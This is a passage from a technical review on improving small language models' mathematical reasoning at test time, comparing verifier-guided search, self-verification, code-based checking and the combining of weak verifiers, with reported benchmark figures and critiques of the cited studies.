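|---|---|
| 1B generator alone, 512 solutions | 1.3 times |
| With a 1.5B scorer | 3 times |
| With a 7B scorer | 10 times |
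| With a 72B scorer | 92 times |

Liu and colleagues report that the 3-billion-parameter model with search used fewer operations than the 405-billion-parameter model (3.07 × 10¹⁷ versus 4.25 × 10¹⁷). Their table lists only the generators, so the count may leave out the scorer. If it does, including a 7-billion-parameter scorer would raise the small model's total to about 10 × 10¹⁷.

At 16 bits per parameter, the 1-billion-parameter generator and 7-billion-parameter scorer still need only 16 gigabytes of memory together, whereas the 405-billion-parameter model needs 810. But a user with room for a 7-billion-parameter scorer could run a generator of that size instead. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 76.8 per cent of MATH500 in a single attempt, more than the small model and its scorer solved with 512 attempts. The two generators come from different model families, so the comparison doesn't isolate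 the effect of search. A similar result with the 1.5-billion-parameter scorer would be stronger evidence for search with small models.

The large model also had only one attempt. Search helps large models too, though less. On MATH500, it raised Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 83.8 to 91.8 per cent and, with the study's usual budgets, the 1-billion-parameter Llama from 26.0 to 66.2 per cent.

### Checking steps by running code

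rStar-Math, a later system by Guan and colleagues, adds a check that does not depend on a learned score. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a review of reasoning methods, describes how a small model writes each step as an explanation with Python code, which the system runs. Monte Carlo tree search combines the steps, guided by a process reward model. Over four rounds, Guan and colleagues used the solutions that the search found for 747,000 problems to train better versions of both the generator and the scorer. A generator with 7 billion parameters then solved 90.0 per cent of MATH and 53.3 per cent of AIME problems.

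In Liu and colleagues' comparison, rStar-Math's 7-billion-parameter model scores 78.4 per cent on MATH500 and 26.7 per cent on AIME 2024 without search. The figures with and without search come from separate evaluations, but they suggest that search still helps a lot after training, especially on AIME. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did better without any search, scoring 92.4 and 63.3 per cent. A user who can choose the generator would therefore have gained more from a model trained on a much larger model's solutions than from this search.

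Running the code exposes crashes and arithmetic errors, but it can't show that a step calculates the right quantity. The mistaken line in the triangle example, 7/0.7 = 10, would run without crashing.

### When the scorer prunes every correct path

When a tree search prunes a correct path by mistake, the path never produces an answer, so no later check can recover it. A mistake in ranking finished solutions is less serious because the correct one stays in the pool, where a vote or a better verifier could still find it. Tree search also has more chances to make a mistake. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) describes best-of-N as a beam search of depth one. A ten-step beam search can make the same kind of selection error ten times.

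Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model gets each right 70 per cent of the time. An independent attempt succeeds with probability $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8 per cent. A guided search writes N versions of each step and keeps one. If there is a correct version, the scorer keeps one 95 per cent of the time. The guided search succeeds with probability

$$\left[0.95\,(1-0.3^N)\right]^{10}.$$

| N | Repeated sampling, at least one correct | Guided search |
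|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11% | 55% |
| 16 | 37% | 60% |
| 32 | 60% | 60% |
| 64 | 84% | 60% |
| 128 | 97% | 60% |

With four versions, guided search does far better than repeated sampling because it does not need to get ten steps in a row right by chance. But it has only a 95 per cent chance of keeping the correct path at each step, so its chance of success over ten steps cannot exceed $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent, however many versions it generates. Repeated sampling has no such limit on coverage.

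Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, observed this crossover with Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They tested two scorers, a process reward model and a value model that estimates the chance of reaching the correct answer from a partial solution. On GSM8K, with one finished solution per problem, search with the process reward model led repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points in coverage. At 16 solutions it was behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, search with the value model lost its lead at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

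To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined the failures of search with the value model. In 77 to 89 per cent of them, the search had generated a partial solution that could still lead to the correct answer, but the value model's scores led it to discard all such partial solutions at some step. Yu and colleagues counted a partial solution as usable if at least one of 4 rollouts on GSM8K, or 16 on MATH, reached the correct answer. Lucky guesses may therefore inflate the share of failures attributed to the value model.

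Guided search used more computation in this comparison because it generated eight candidates for every path it kept. Its 32 finished solutions required generating roughly as much text as 256 independent ones. At equal computation, repeated sampling would catch up with guided search even sooner.

The comparison favoured repeated sampling in another respect, because coverage assumes a perfect final check, which ordinary mathematics problems don't have. Guided search could have lower coverage and still submit more correct answers if a larger share of its finished solutions were correct. The crossover matters most where a proof checker or a good test suite chooses the final answer.

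This also helps reconcile the results with those of Snell and colleagues, who measured the accuracy of submitted answers and found that beam search helped on fairly hard problems. Yu and colleagues also found large early gains on medium-difficulty problems. But with 32 solutions, the value model's deficit grew from 3 points on the easiest MATH problems to 24 on the hardest, and to 33 when training had left out the hardest level. Hard problems have few correct paths, so one mistake is more likely to remove them all.

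A search can reduce the damage by relying less on the scores. Yu and colleagues chose which paths to keep at random, giving higher-scoring paths a better chance. This raised the share of pruning decisions that kept a usable path by up to 6 percentage points on MATH and 12 on problems from a level left out of training. They measured only the pruning decisions, so it is uncertain whether this improves final accuracy.

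### How often to check

A search can also prune less often. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, noticed that a scorer's ratings often barely changed between neighbouring steps. Their method, VG-Search, scores and prunes the paths, extends each remaining path for g − 1 steps without a check, and then writes several versions of the next step. With g = 1 this is beam search, and they treat it as best-of-N when g equals the length of a solution.

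The best interval between checks depended on the generator. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, checking every third step reached about 88 per cent on MATH500, while checking every step took about four times as much computation to reach 87.5 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has no special training in mathematics, did best with a check at every step. Harder MATH problems needed more frequent checks, while fewer checks usually sufficed at larger budgets. At high budgets, checking every second step with a 7-billion-parameter scorer beat checking every step with the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

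The table shows the results on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Chen and colleagues used 250 separate problems to choose the interval for each difficulty level and budget.

| Solutions | Best-of-N | Beam search | DVTS | VG-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 89.2% | 90.1% |
| 128 | 87.4% | 89.3% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| 256 | 87.2% | 88.8% | 89.5% | 90.4% |

VG-Search solves only two to five more problems out of 500 than DVTS, but it uses 41 to 49 per cent less computation, mostly because it generates fewer continuations. The method chose the interval using the problems' difficulty labels, which a new problem would not have.

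In *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026) claim the opposite about budgets, that finer checks win as computation grows. Their results support this only for hard problems, where beam search with step scores led best-of-N by 2.6 points with four candidates and 7.7 points with 32. On easy problems, it trailed by 2.6 and 2.3 points at the same candidate counts, although they write that step scores win at both difficulty levels when the budget is high. The two methods also used different scorers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking more often.

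Their theory is unreliable too. It gives the success rate as

$$1-(1-p)^N(1-r),$$

where p is the chance that one solution is correct and r the chance that the verifier identifies a correct one. If r is zero, the formula still gives the full coverage, as though a verifier that never finds the correct answer made no difference. Chen and colleagues used the same scorer at different intervals, so their evidence on budgets is better. Both groups found that harder mathematics problems benefit more from frequent checks, although on AIME Chen and colleagues got better results with fewer checks at medium and high budgets.

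### Models trained to reason at length

Recent reasoning models write much longer solutions and may correct earlier mistakes. A scorer that prunes a path after a wrong step could discard a solution that would have ended up correct.

Agarwal and colleagues report that wider beams either did not help such models or made them less accurate. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell sharply once the search kept more than two paths. With a beam of eight, it solved 76.7 per cent of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 83.3 per cent for a majority vote over eight samples. The two methods used almost the same number of tokens. Qwen3-32B scored 83.3 per cent with the beam and 90.0 per cent with the vote.

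But the beam search used no reward model and kept the partial solutions to which the model assigned the highest probability. The result is therefore evidence against searching for the most probable text, but it doesn't show whether a good step scorer would help. The smallest of the named models also has 32 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues used reward models with smaller reasoning models. The score of the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 92.4 to 95.2 per cent on MATH500 and from 63.3 to 83.3 per cent on AIME 2024. Their strategy could choose best-of-N, which doesn't prune partial solutions, as well as beam search or DVTS, so the gain may not come from pruning. Majority voting alone also greatly improved the 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model's score on the same AIME problems.

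Step scorers may also need different training for these models. The two 8-billion-parameter scorers in the multiple-of-30 example were trained on solutions averaging 237 and 333 tokens, while QwQ-32B's solutions in Agarwal and colleagues' voting experiment averaged about 13,000.

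## Small models as checkers of their own answers

A user without memory to spare for a reward model can ask the small model to judge its own answers. For some questions, judging an answer is easier than solving the problem. One MATH problem states that half the value of 3x − 9 is x + 37 and asks for x. Solving it takes several steps of algebra, but checking an answer only requires substituting it for x. An answer of 83 is correct because both sides equal 120, while 383 is wrong because the sides equal 570 and 420.

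Other questions have no such shortcut. In the earlier problem about the smallest multiple of 30 whose only digits are 0 and 2, it is easy to confirm that 2220 has the right digits and is divisible by 30, but confirming that it is the smallest means ruling out every smaller number, which is most of the work of solving the problem. On a factual question, a model that misremembers a date has nothing else to compare it with. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, found that most models gain nothing from checking their own answers on tasks that involve retrieving information or that need reasoning beyond their ability.

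A model may not check an answer by substitution, even when that would be a shortcut. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) includes a wrong solution to the problem about 3x − 9, in which a small model doubled 37 and got 374. The verifier, another small model specially trained to check solutions, marked every step correct and approved the answer 383 without substituting it into the equation.

### Measuring the gap

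Song and colleagues measure how useful a check is by the generation–verification gap. This is the accuracy of a model's answers after the check has filtered or reweighted them, minus their accuracy before. Suppose a model solves a problem in a fraction p of attempts, and its check accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The gap for that problem is then

$$\frac{tp}{tp+f(1-p)}-p .$$

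The first term is the precision ceiling, so the gap is the most that unlimited sampling could gain with this check. The gap is zero if the model accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative if it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate. A positive gap shows only that the model's verdicts carry some information, not that the model checks better than it solves, as the name might suggest.

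A model that is right 99 per cent of the time cannot have a gap above one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides each problem's gap by 1 minus the solve rate, the room left for improvement. The table shows both measures for a check that accepts 80 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones.

| Solve rate | Accuracy after the check | Gap | Relative gap |
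|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 8 points | 9% |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points | 33% |
| 80% | 89% | 9 points | 44% |

In the experiments, models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families wrote 128 answers to each GSM8K and MATH question and judged each answer once. All were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions. One method scored each answer by the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". In another, the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, and in a third it compared answers in pairs in a knockout tournament.

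The weakest models, including two Qwen models with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 2 7B, had a zero or negative gap with nearly every method, even though they solved a fair number of the problems. Parameter count doesn't reliably predict the gap, since Llama 3 8B is only slightly larger than Llama 2 7B but had a positive gap when it reasoned before scoring. With the one-word verdict, the gap was sometimes zero or negative even for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

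When models reasoned before scoring, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation spent on their initial training, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. Song and colleagues treat the rise as a scaling law for self-improvement, but it need not mean better judgement. In the table, the relative gap rises with the solve rate even though the check's error rates never change, while the absolute gap rises and then falls. Song and colleagues' tests with one model judging another's answers are better evidence that stronger models judge better. The gap grew with the verifier's ability when the generator was held fixed, and shrank as the generator improved when the verifier was held fixed.

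### Correcting without outside feedback

A model can also look for mistakes in a single answer and rewrite it, rather than choose among several. This method looked less promising once researchers tested it without outside feedback. Jie Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way and sometimes made it worse. They noted that some earlier successes had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati found in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (2024) that GPT-4's performance on puzzles and planning collapsed when it criticised its own answers, but improved greatly when a sound external checker judged them.

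Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) tested smaller models, Gemma 7B and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*. They separated the decision to revise from the revision. A verifier judges the answer, and if it rejects it, a refiner writes a critique and a new solution.

To create training data for the refiner, each model compared its own wrong solutions with correct ones to the same question and wrote critiques explaining the errors. Critiques were kept only if they led the model to the correct answer. Of about 57,000 critiques that Llama wrote for GSM8K questions, 14,499 were kept. The refiner then learned to write such critiques without seeing a correct solution. The training used no text from a stronger model.

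They combined this refiner with three verifiers: the small model itself, trained to predict whether its solutions were correct; GPT-4; and the answer key. The table gives accuracy on three of the five datasets. The MATH column covers 181 easy problems, and QASC is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Model and verifier | GSM8K | MATH subset | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, no revision | 37.2% | 23.8% | 65.9% |
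| With its own check | 37.5% | 23.8% | 65.6% |
| With GPT-4's check | 41.4% | 26.5% | 68.1% |
| With the answer key | 46.0% | 31.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 7B, no revision | 36.3% | 27.1% | 65.0% |
| With its own check | 36.7% | 27.1% | 65.2% |
| With GPT-4's check | 42.5% | 39.2% | 72.8% |
| With the answer key | 47.4% | 44.2% | 77.3% |

When GPT-4 checked the answers, revision raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points for Llama and 8.3 for Gemma across all five datasets. Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 14.6 per cent in their introduction, but that figure is relative to the starting accuracy and corresponds to 6.3 percentage points.

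The models' own checks did little because they rarely led to a revision. Llama's check rejected 19 per cent of its GSM8K answers, although 63 per cent were wrong. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, Gemma's check rejected 0.6 per cent of its answers, although 33 per cent were wrong. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the rejection threshold that gave the highest accuracy on separate questions, and because the checks were so unreliable, that threshold left most answers unchanged.

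The refiner was also a limit. Even when the answer key identified every wrong answer, Llama fixed only 14 per cent of them on GSM8K. It fixed 54 per cent on CommonsenseQA, but a rejection there rules out one of five options, so guessing at random among the other four would fix 25 per cent.

Correction also changes which errors of the verifier do the most harm. In repeated sampling, rejecting a correct answer merely costs another attempt. Here the refiner replaces the correct answer and may spoil it. Let p be the share of first answers that are correct, and let the verifier accept correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. If a revision fixes a wrong answer with probability r and spoils a correct one with probability d, accuracy changes by

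$$(1-p)(1-f)\,r \;-\; p(1-t)\,d .$$

Suppose a model's first answer is correct 40 per cent of the time (p = 0.4), and it revises every answer the verifier rejects. Revision corrects 14 per cent of the rejected wrong answers (r = 0.14) and makes half of the rejected correct answers wrong (d = 0.5). A verifier that rejects every wrong answer and no correct ones raises accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. If it also rejects 42 per cent of the correct answers, the gain disappears.

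A larger external model is not automatically a safer verifier than the small model itself. A Llama 2 13B model with further training scored 42.7 per cent on GSM8K before revision. Revision lowered the score to 31.5 per cent when GPT-3.5 checked the answers, but left it almost unchanged, at 42.8 per cent, when the model checked its own. Accuracy can fall only if the refiner turns correct answers into wrong ones, so GPT-3.5 must have rejected at least a quarter of the correct answers.

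The same weak self-checks were more useful for choosing among several answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten solutions per question and held a vote, weighting each solution by the small model's own estimate of how likely it was to be correct. Llama's GSM8K score rose to 44.3 per cent, higher than with GPT-4's check and one revision, and Gemma's rose to 39.5 per cent, lower than with GPT-4. They found the weighted vote better than a plain one but gave no figures for the plain vote, so it is unclear how much the weights contributed. Sampling ten solutions took 4.5 times as long as a single attempt, while self-correction took 1.3 to 1.4 times as long.

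### Judges that reason before they decide

A generative verifier writes an analysis of a solution, then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct. The probability it assigns to "Yes" is the solution's score. Because the analysis can differ each time, a system can sample several and average the scores. Writing the analysis first is meant to help the model notice errors that it would miss if it had to give a score immediately.

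Kang and colleagues tested this with models of 360 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model wrote 64 solutions per problem, and a copy of the same model judged each solution eight times. The system added up the scores of solutions with the same final answer and submitted the answer with the highest total. In the table, the untrained judge follows a prompt, while the trained judge has learned from analyses by GPT-4o mini. The last column gives results with an added check that runs code.

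| Model and benchmark | Majority vote | Untrained judge | Trained judge | Trained judge and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M, GSM8K | 28.5% | 28.5% | 31.4% | 39.9% |
| SmolLM2 360M, MATH500 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, GSM8K | 61.7% | 62.6% | 66.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, MATH500 | 42.8% | 43.0% | 44.6% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 69.5% | 70.6% | 71.9% | 74.6% |
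| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH500 | 45.8% | 46.0% | 45.4% | 50.6% |

The untrained judges added about 1 point at most to a plain vote. Training helped in five of the six cases, by 1 to 3 points, but on MATH500 the trained Llama judge did no better than the vote. That judge was more useful with fewer solutions, scoring 36.0 per cent with four per problem, compared with 33.2 for the vote. Llama's analyses were also long, averaging 4,431 tokens for each MATH solution, while the solutions themselves averaged 574.

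Small models fail at checking answers partly because they cannot do the arithmetic it requires. In a test that used no extra training, Kang and colleagues gave two Llama models sums of 3 to 10 three-digit numbers to check, half of them with answers wrong by up to 5 per cent. As the sums grew longer, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped sharply, while the 3-billion-parameter model's stayed steady. Most of the drop disappeared when the smaller model wrote a short program to do the sum instead.

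### What running code adds

Kang and colleagues' T1 method has two stages. In the first, the small model reads the problem and a candidate solution and writes four Python programs to test whether the solution is correct. The system runs the programs, each of which prints True or False, and discards the solution if none prints True. In the second stage, a generative verifier or a process reward model of the same size scores the remaining solutions, and the system combines the scores by final answer as before.

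On the problem about 3x − 9, the program solved the equation with an algebra library, compared the result with 383 and printed False. The generative verifier had approved the same solution.

With a process reward model in the second stage, the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 53.2 per cent on MATH500. It scored 47.4 per cent with the reward model alone and 52.4 with the code check alone, so nearly all the improvement came from the code. The extra computation does not explain the improvement, because when Kang and colleagues replaced the code check with a second round of judging without code, the generative verifier's score rose only from 45.4 to 46.0 per cent, compared with 50.6 with code.

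The reported figures for the generative verifier imply that the trained Llama judge accepted 78 per cent of correct MATH500 solutions and 18 per cent of wrong ones. With the code check, it accepted 74 per cent of correct solutions and 8 per cent of wrong ones. The check therefore mainly removes false acceptances, and it roughly doubles the ratio of true to false acceptance rates, from 4.3 to 8.9. However, on a problem that the model solves in 2 per cent of attempts, the precision ceiling would rise only from 8 to 15 per cent.

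One lost solution had the correct answer, 3√3/4. The program calculated the same value as a decimal but printed False when it compared this with the exact expression, because the library does not treat the two forms as identical. The code check also lowered accuracy in geometry and on the hardest level of MATH500. It worked best on problems of medium difficulty in algebra, number theory and counting, where a program can often calculate the answer.

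T1's best-known result is that the 1-billion-parameter Llama outperforms Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, but the larger model had one attempt at each problem, while the smaller one had up to 64, each checked by a verifier. With the process reward model and no code check, the smaller model also matched the larger one, but it needed all 64 solutions. A more informative result is that the 1-billion-parameter generative verifier with the code check selected better answers than an 8-billion-parameter one without it. This matters to users whose machines cannot fit the larger verifier in memory.

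Part of T1's benefit may come from solving the problem again with better tools. A model that can write a program to solve the equation could have used that program to answer the question directly. Kang and colleagues compared T1 with voting and with other verifiers, including an earlier one that also runs code, but not with a generator that can run code. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement depends on using the tool as a check.

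Their theory does not settle this either. They argue that, to judge whether a + b = c for numbers up to M, a model without a tool must store an amount of information proportional to M³, while a model with a calculator doesn't need to store any. They treat addition as a table to memorise, but a model that had learned the rule for carrying digits could check any sum without the table.

For questions of fact, the tool is a search engine that retrieves three passages from Wikipedia, and the small model checks the claims in the solution against them. On health, economics and history questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, this check usually did better than a process reward model alone, but the results varied with the quality of the passages. Accuracy rose markedly when GPT-4o wrote a reference text for each question, though that result is an upper bound because the stronger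 model's text may contain the answer.

### Training a model to check

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models better at checking answers without a tool. They trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning. Each model solved mathematics problems, and its solutions were marked against an answer key. The model then judged equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and received a reward for each correct verdict, but not for solving the problems. For comparison, they also trained the same models in the usual way, with rewards for correct answers.

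Afterwards, each model judged solutions by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how often its verdict was correct.

| Judge | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the smallest model to check solutions improved its judgement by 17 points, while training it to solve problems made almost no difference. For the largest model, training to check beat training to solve by less than a point. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that self-verification does not naturally improve with model size, but their own untrained models judged better as they got larger. They do not report what share of the solutions was correct. If it was 62 per cent, a judge that always answered "correct"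 would be as accurate as the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The effect on search was modest. The smallest model answered each question many times, judged its own answers, and combined the verdicts with a majority vote. Each cell gives the accuracy of the majority vote alone, then with the verdicts added.

| Qwen2.5 1.5B | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.2 → 52.4% | 22.4 → 22.3% | 14.3 → 10.7% |
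| Trained to solve | 54.2 → 53.0% | 23.4 → 23.6% | 15.8 → 13.6% |
| Trained to check | 55.2 → 56.4% | 25.8 → 27.2% | 16.2 → 16.2% |

Before training, the model's verdicts did not change the vote's score on two benchmarks and lowered it by 3.6 points on Minerva. After training, they no longer lowered the Minerva score, and they added just over a point on MATH500 and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. On AIME 2025, the vote got one more problem out of 30 right with the verdicts than without them.

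Models trained only to check solutions also solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. Averaged over six benchmarks, the smallest model scored 21.7 per cent after training to check and 20.2 after training to solve. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 38.4 and 38.9 per cent, but the version trained to check used about a quarter as many tokens. That version did clearly worse on AIME 2025, scoring 11.7 per cent against 18.1. Chen and colleagues think that models trained to check notice their mistakes sooner and waste fewer steps. Another possibility is that judging a solution often requires solving the problem again, so training to check also gives practice in solving.

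In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) compare models that learn by imitating successful solutions with models that learn from a signal of whether their own attempts succeed. They prove that, under certain conditions, imitation falls further behind as answers get longer. One condition is that the base model's correct solutions vary widely. An imitator then has to reproduce many styles of solution, while a model that learns from its own results can concentrate on whatever works for it. The success signal is used during training, so the result is not evidence that a small model can pick out its own correct answers afterwards.

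Training with an answer key gives the model outside information that it must generalise to new questions, while running a program gives it fresh information about the question at hand, including products and sums it would get wrong by itself. On MATH500, the code check added about 5 points to the 1-billion-parameter Llama's score, and trained self-checks added 1.2 points to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen's. The models and selection methods differ, so the comparison is rough. Tools also need some training to work well. Kang and colleagues trained their models to write the checking programs on examples from GPT-4o mini, and a tenth of those examples was enough to keep most of the benefit.

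### Checks inside long answers

Most of the evidence against self-correction comes from models that gave short answers. Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning often write, partway through a long answer, that they should check a step. If these checks worked, a small model could correct itself without a separate verifier.

Chen and colleagues cite later analyses that found most of these checks to be "fake verification", in which the model appears to review its reasoning but the review hardly affects the final answer. To test this kind of checking themselves, they took partial solutions by Qwen2.5 7B to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes, and asked three versions of the model to continue. The version trained to solve problems recovered from the mistakes only slightly more often than the original model, while the one trained to check recovered much more often. Reinforcement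 learning on final answers therefore did little to teach this model to find errors, but a small model can learn to find them when training rewards it for doing so.

This result only partly revises the older conclusion. The planted mistakes came from another model and may be easier to detect than errors caused by the solver's own misunderstanding. The experiment also left out small models distilled from large reasoning models. These distilled models are much stronger solvers and may have learned to check answers better from their teacher models.

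A model that catches its errors while writing generates more correct candidates, but it may still be unable to identify which of its finished answers is right. In Komiyama and colleagues' test of GPT-OSS-20B, for example, choosing an answer by the model's own certainty worked less well than a plain vote.

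## Combining imperfect checkers and dividing compute between solving and checking

Several weak checkers together might pick out a rare correct answer when one cannot, provided they make different mistakes. Suppose three checkers each accept 80 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. One acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 4. If the checkers err independently, three acceptances multiply the odds by 64. For a model that is right in 2 per cent of attempts, an answer that passes all three is correct 57 per cent of the time. If the checkers always agree, three acceptances multiply the odds by only 4, and an answer that passes is correct 8 per cent of the time.

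### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Checkers also differ in quality, so a system should give the better ones more weight. Finding out which are better normally takes many labelled answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, which estimates each checker's accuracy mainly from how often it agrees with the others.

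Suppose half of all answers are correct, and three independent checkers are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. The first two agree on 74 per cent of answers, the first and third on 66 per cent, and the second and third on 62 per cent. For two checkers with accuracies a and b,

$$2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = (2a-1)(2b-1),$$

so the three agreement rates give three equations for the three accuracies, and nobody needs to know which answers are correct. The equations also have a mirror-image solution of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. To rule it out, Weaver has to assume that most checkers do better than chance.

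Weaver estimates separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. It first scales every score to between 0 and 1, converts it to a yes or no, and drops checkers that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. It then combines the remaining verdicts by multiplying odds, as in the opening example, and submits the answer with the highest resulting probability. It needs labels for five to ten questions per benchmark to set thresholds and estimate the overall share of correct answers.

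Weaver used 33 reward models and judges to choose among 100 answers per question from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. It averaged 87.7 per cent on four benchmarks, compared with 72.2 per cent for a majority vote. An unweighted average of ten leading reward models scored only 69.1 per cent. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with checkers of up to 8 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Weaver | Coverage |
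|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 69.0% | 80.0% | 99.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 30.5% | 47.1% | 95.2% |
| MMLU, college subjects | 72.7% | 85.7% | 98.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.4% | 67.2% | 96.8% |

Weaver scores 10 to 17 points higher than the vote but remains far below coverage. Part of that gap probably cannot be closed. On GPQA, the small Llama has higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one (95 against 81 per cent), most likely because its answers vary more and a hundred guesses among four options will usually include the right one.

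Some of the results depend on choices that a new user would have to make again. The larger system averaged 79.4 per cent when it kept every checker and 85.2 per cent with the best rule for dropping some. In another test, the result was 84.5 per cent with labels for 1 per cent of the questions and 87.5 per cent with labels for 5 per cent. The GPQA result is in doubt. Saad-Falcon's group reports 72.1 per cent for the larger Llama, but when Iyengar used the scores the group released, he got only about 43 per cent, no better than a single attempt. The released scores may come from a different version of the system.

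Most people using a small model can't run 33 checkers on every answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined score. It needs less than a gigabyte of memory, keeps about 98 per cent of Weaver's accuracy and cuts the computation spent on checking by 99.97 per cent. But they trained it on 80 per cent of a benchmark's data and tested it on the rest, so the result does not show that it would work on a new kind of question. Training it also requires running the full set of checkers once to produce the scores it learns from.

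### Judges that share mistakes

Weaver's calculation assumes that the checkers err independently of one another, given whether an answer is correct. The errors of the eight judge models in Weaver's released data are not independent in this way. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong MATH500 answers passed at least six of the eight judges. On average, a judge accepted 51 per cent of wrong answers. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, only about 15 per cent of the wrong answers would have passed six or more.

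Each additional checker helps less. When Saad-Falcon's group added checkers one at a time, starting with the most accurate, using 15 gained at most 8.5 points over using the best one alone, and the later ones added little. The group attributes the shrinking gains to biases that the checkers share on hard questions.

Small checkers may share a simpler fault, which is accepting almost everything. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had mathematicians mark 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that three frontier models wrote to recent competition problems. They tested 29 verifiers on the same steps and found that the weak ones marked nearly every step correct. The scores they report imply that Qwen2.5-7B accepted about 84 per cent of correct steps and 87 per cent of wrong ones, while the newer Qwen3-8B accepted about 93 per cent of correct steps and 62 per cent of wrong ones. At least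 49 per cent of the wrong steps must therefore have passed both models. No weighting of the two verdicts could expose a wrong step that both models accept, though a small model's own errors may be easier to spot than a frontier model's.

### When more judge calls lower precision

A system can also call a judge several times on each answer and take the majority verdict. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the probabilities that a majority of k calls accepts a correct and a wrong answer. The precision ceiling depends on the ratio of the two, so k calls give a lower ceiling than one call exactly when

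$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1},$$

that is, when the additional calls increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* illustrates this with a model that is right 40 per cent of the time. Suppose 60 per cent of its wrong answers each pass three-quarters of the verifier calls, and the rest pass one call in twenty. A single call accepts 47 per cent of wrong answers, but a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60 per cent, because every answer that usually passes a single call now passes the vote. If 90 per cent of correct answers always pass and the others never do, extra calls don't change the true acceptance rate, and the ceiling falls from 56 to 50 per cent.

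A majority vote can raise the ceiling even when it accepts more wrong answers. If every correct answer passes 60 per cent of the calls, a large majority vote accepts all of them. True acceptances then grow by a factor of 1.67 and false acceptances by only 1.28, so the ceiling rises from 46 to 53 per cent.

Real judges show both patterns. The table compares using nine judge calls with using one. Each call goes to one of the eight judges at random, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote the answers.

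| Change from one call to nine | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Effect on the ceiling | falls on 61% of problems | rises on 86% of questions |
| Average ceiling | stays at about 72% | rises from 57 to 64% |
| Success with 4 candidates | almost no change | + 1.2 points |
| Success with 64 candidates | almost no change | + 4.8 points |

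On MATH500, most of the judges often accept the same wrong answer, so a majority vote mainly confirms the error. On GPQA, it is more common for only a minority to accept a wrong answer, and the majority outvotes them. Calling one small model repeatedly would probably help less than calling eight different judges, because every call would share that model's systematic errors.

### Another attempt or another judgement

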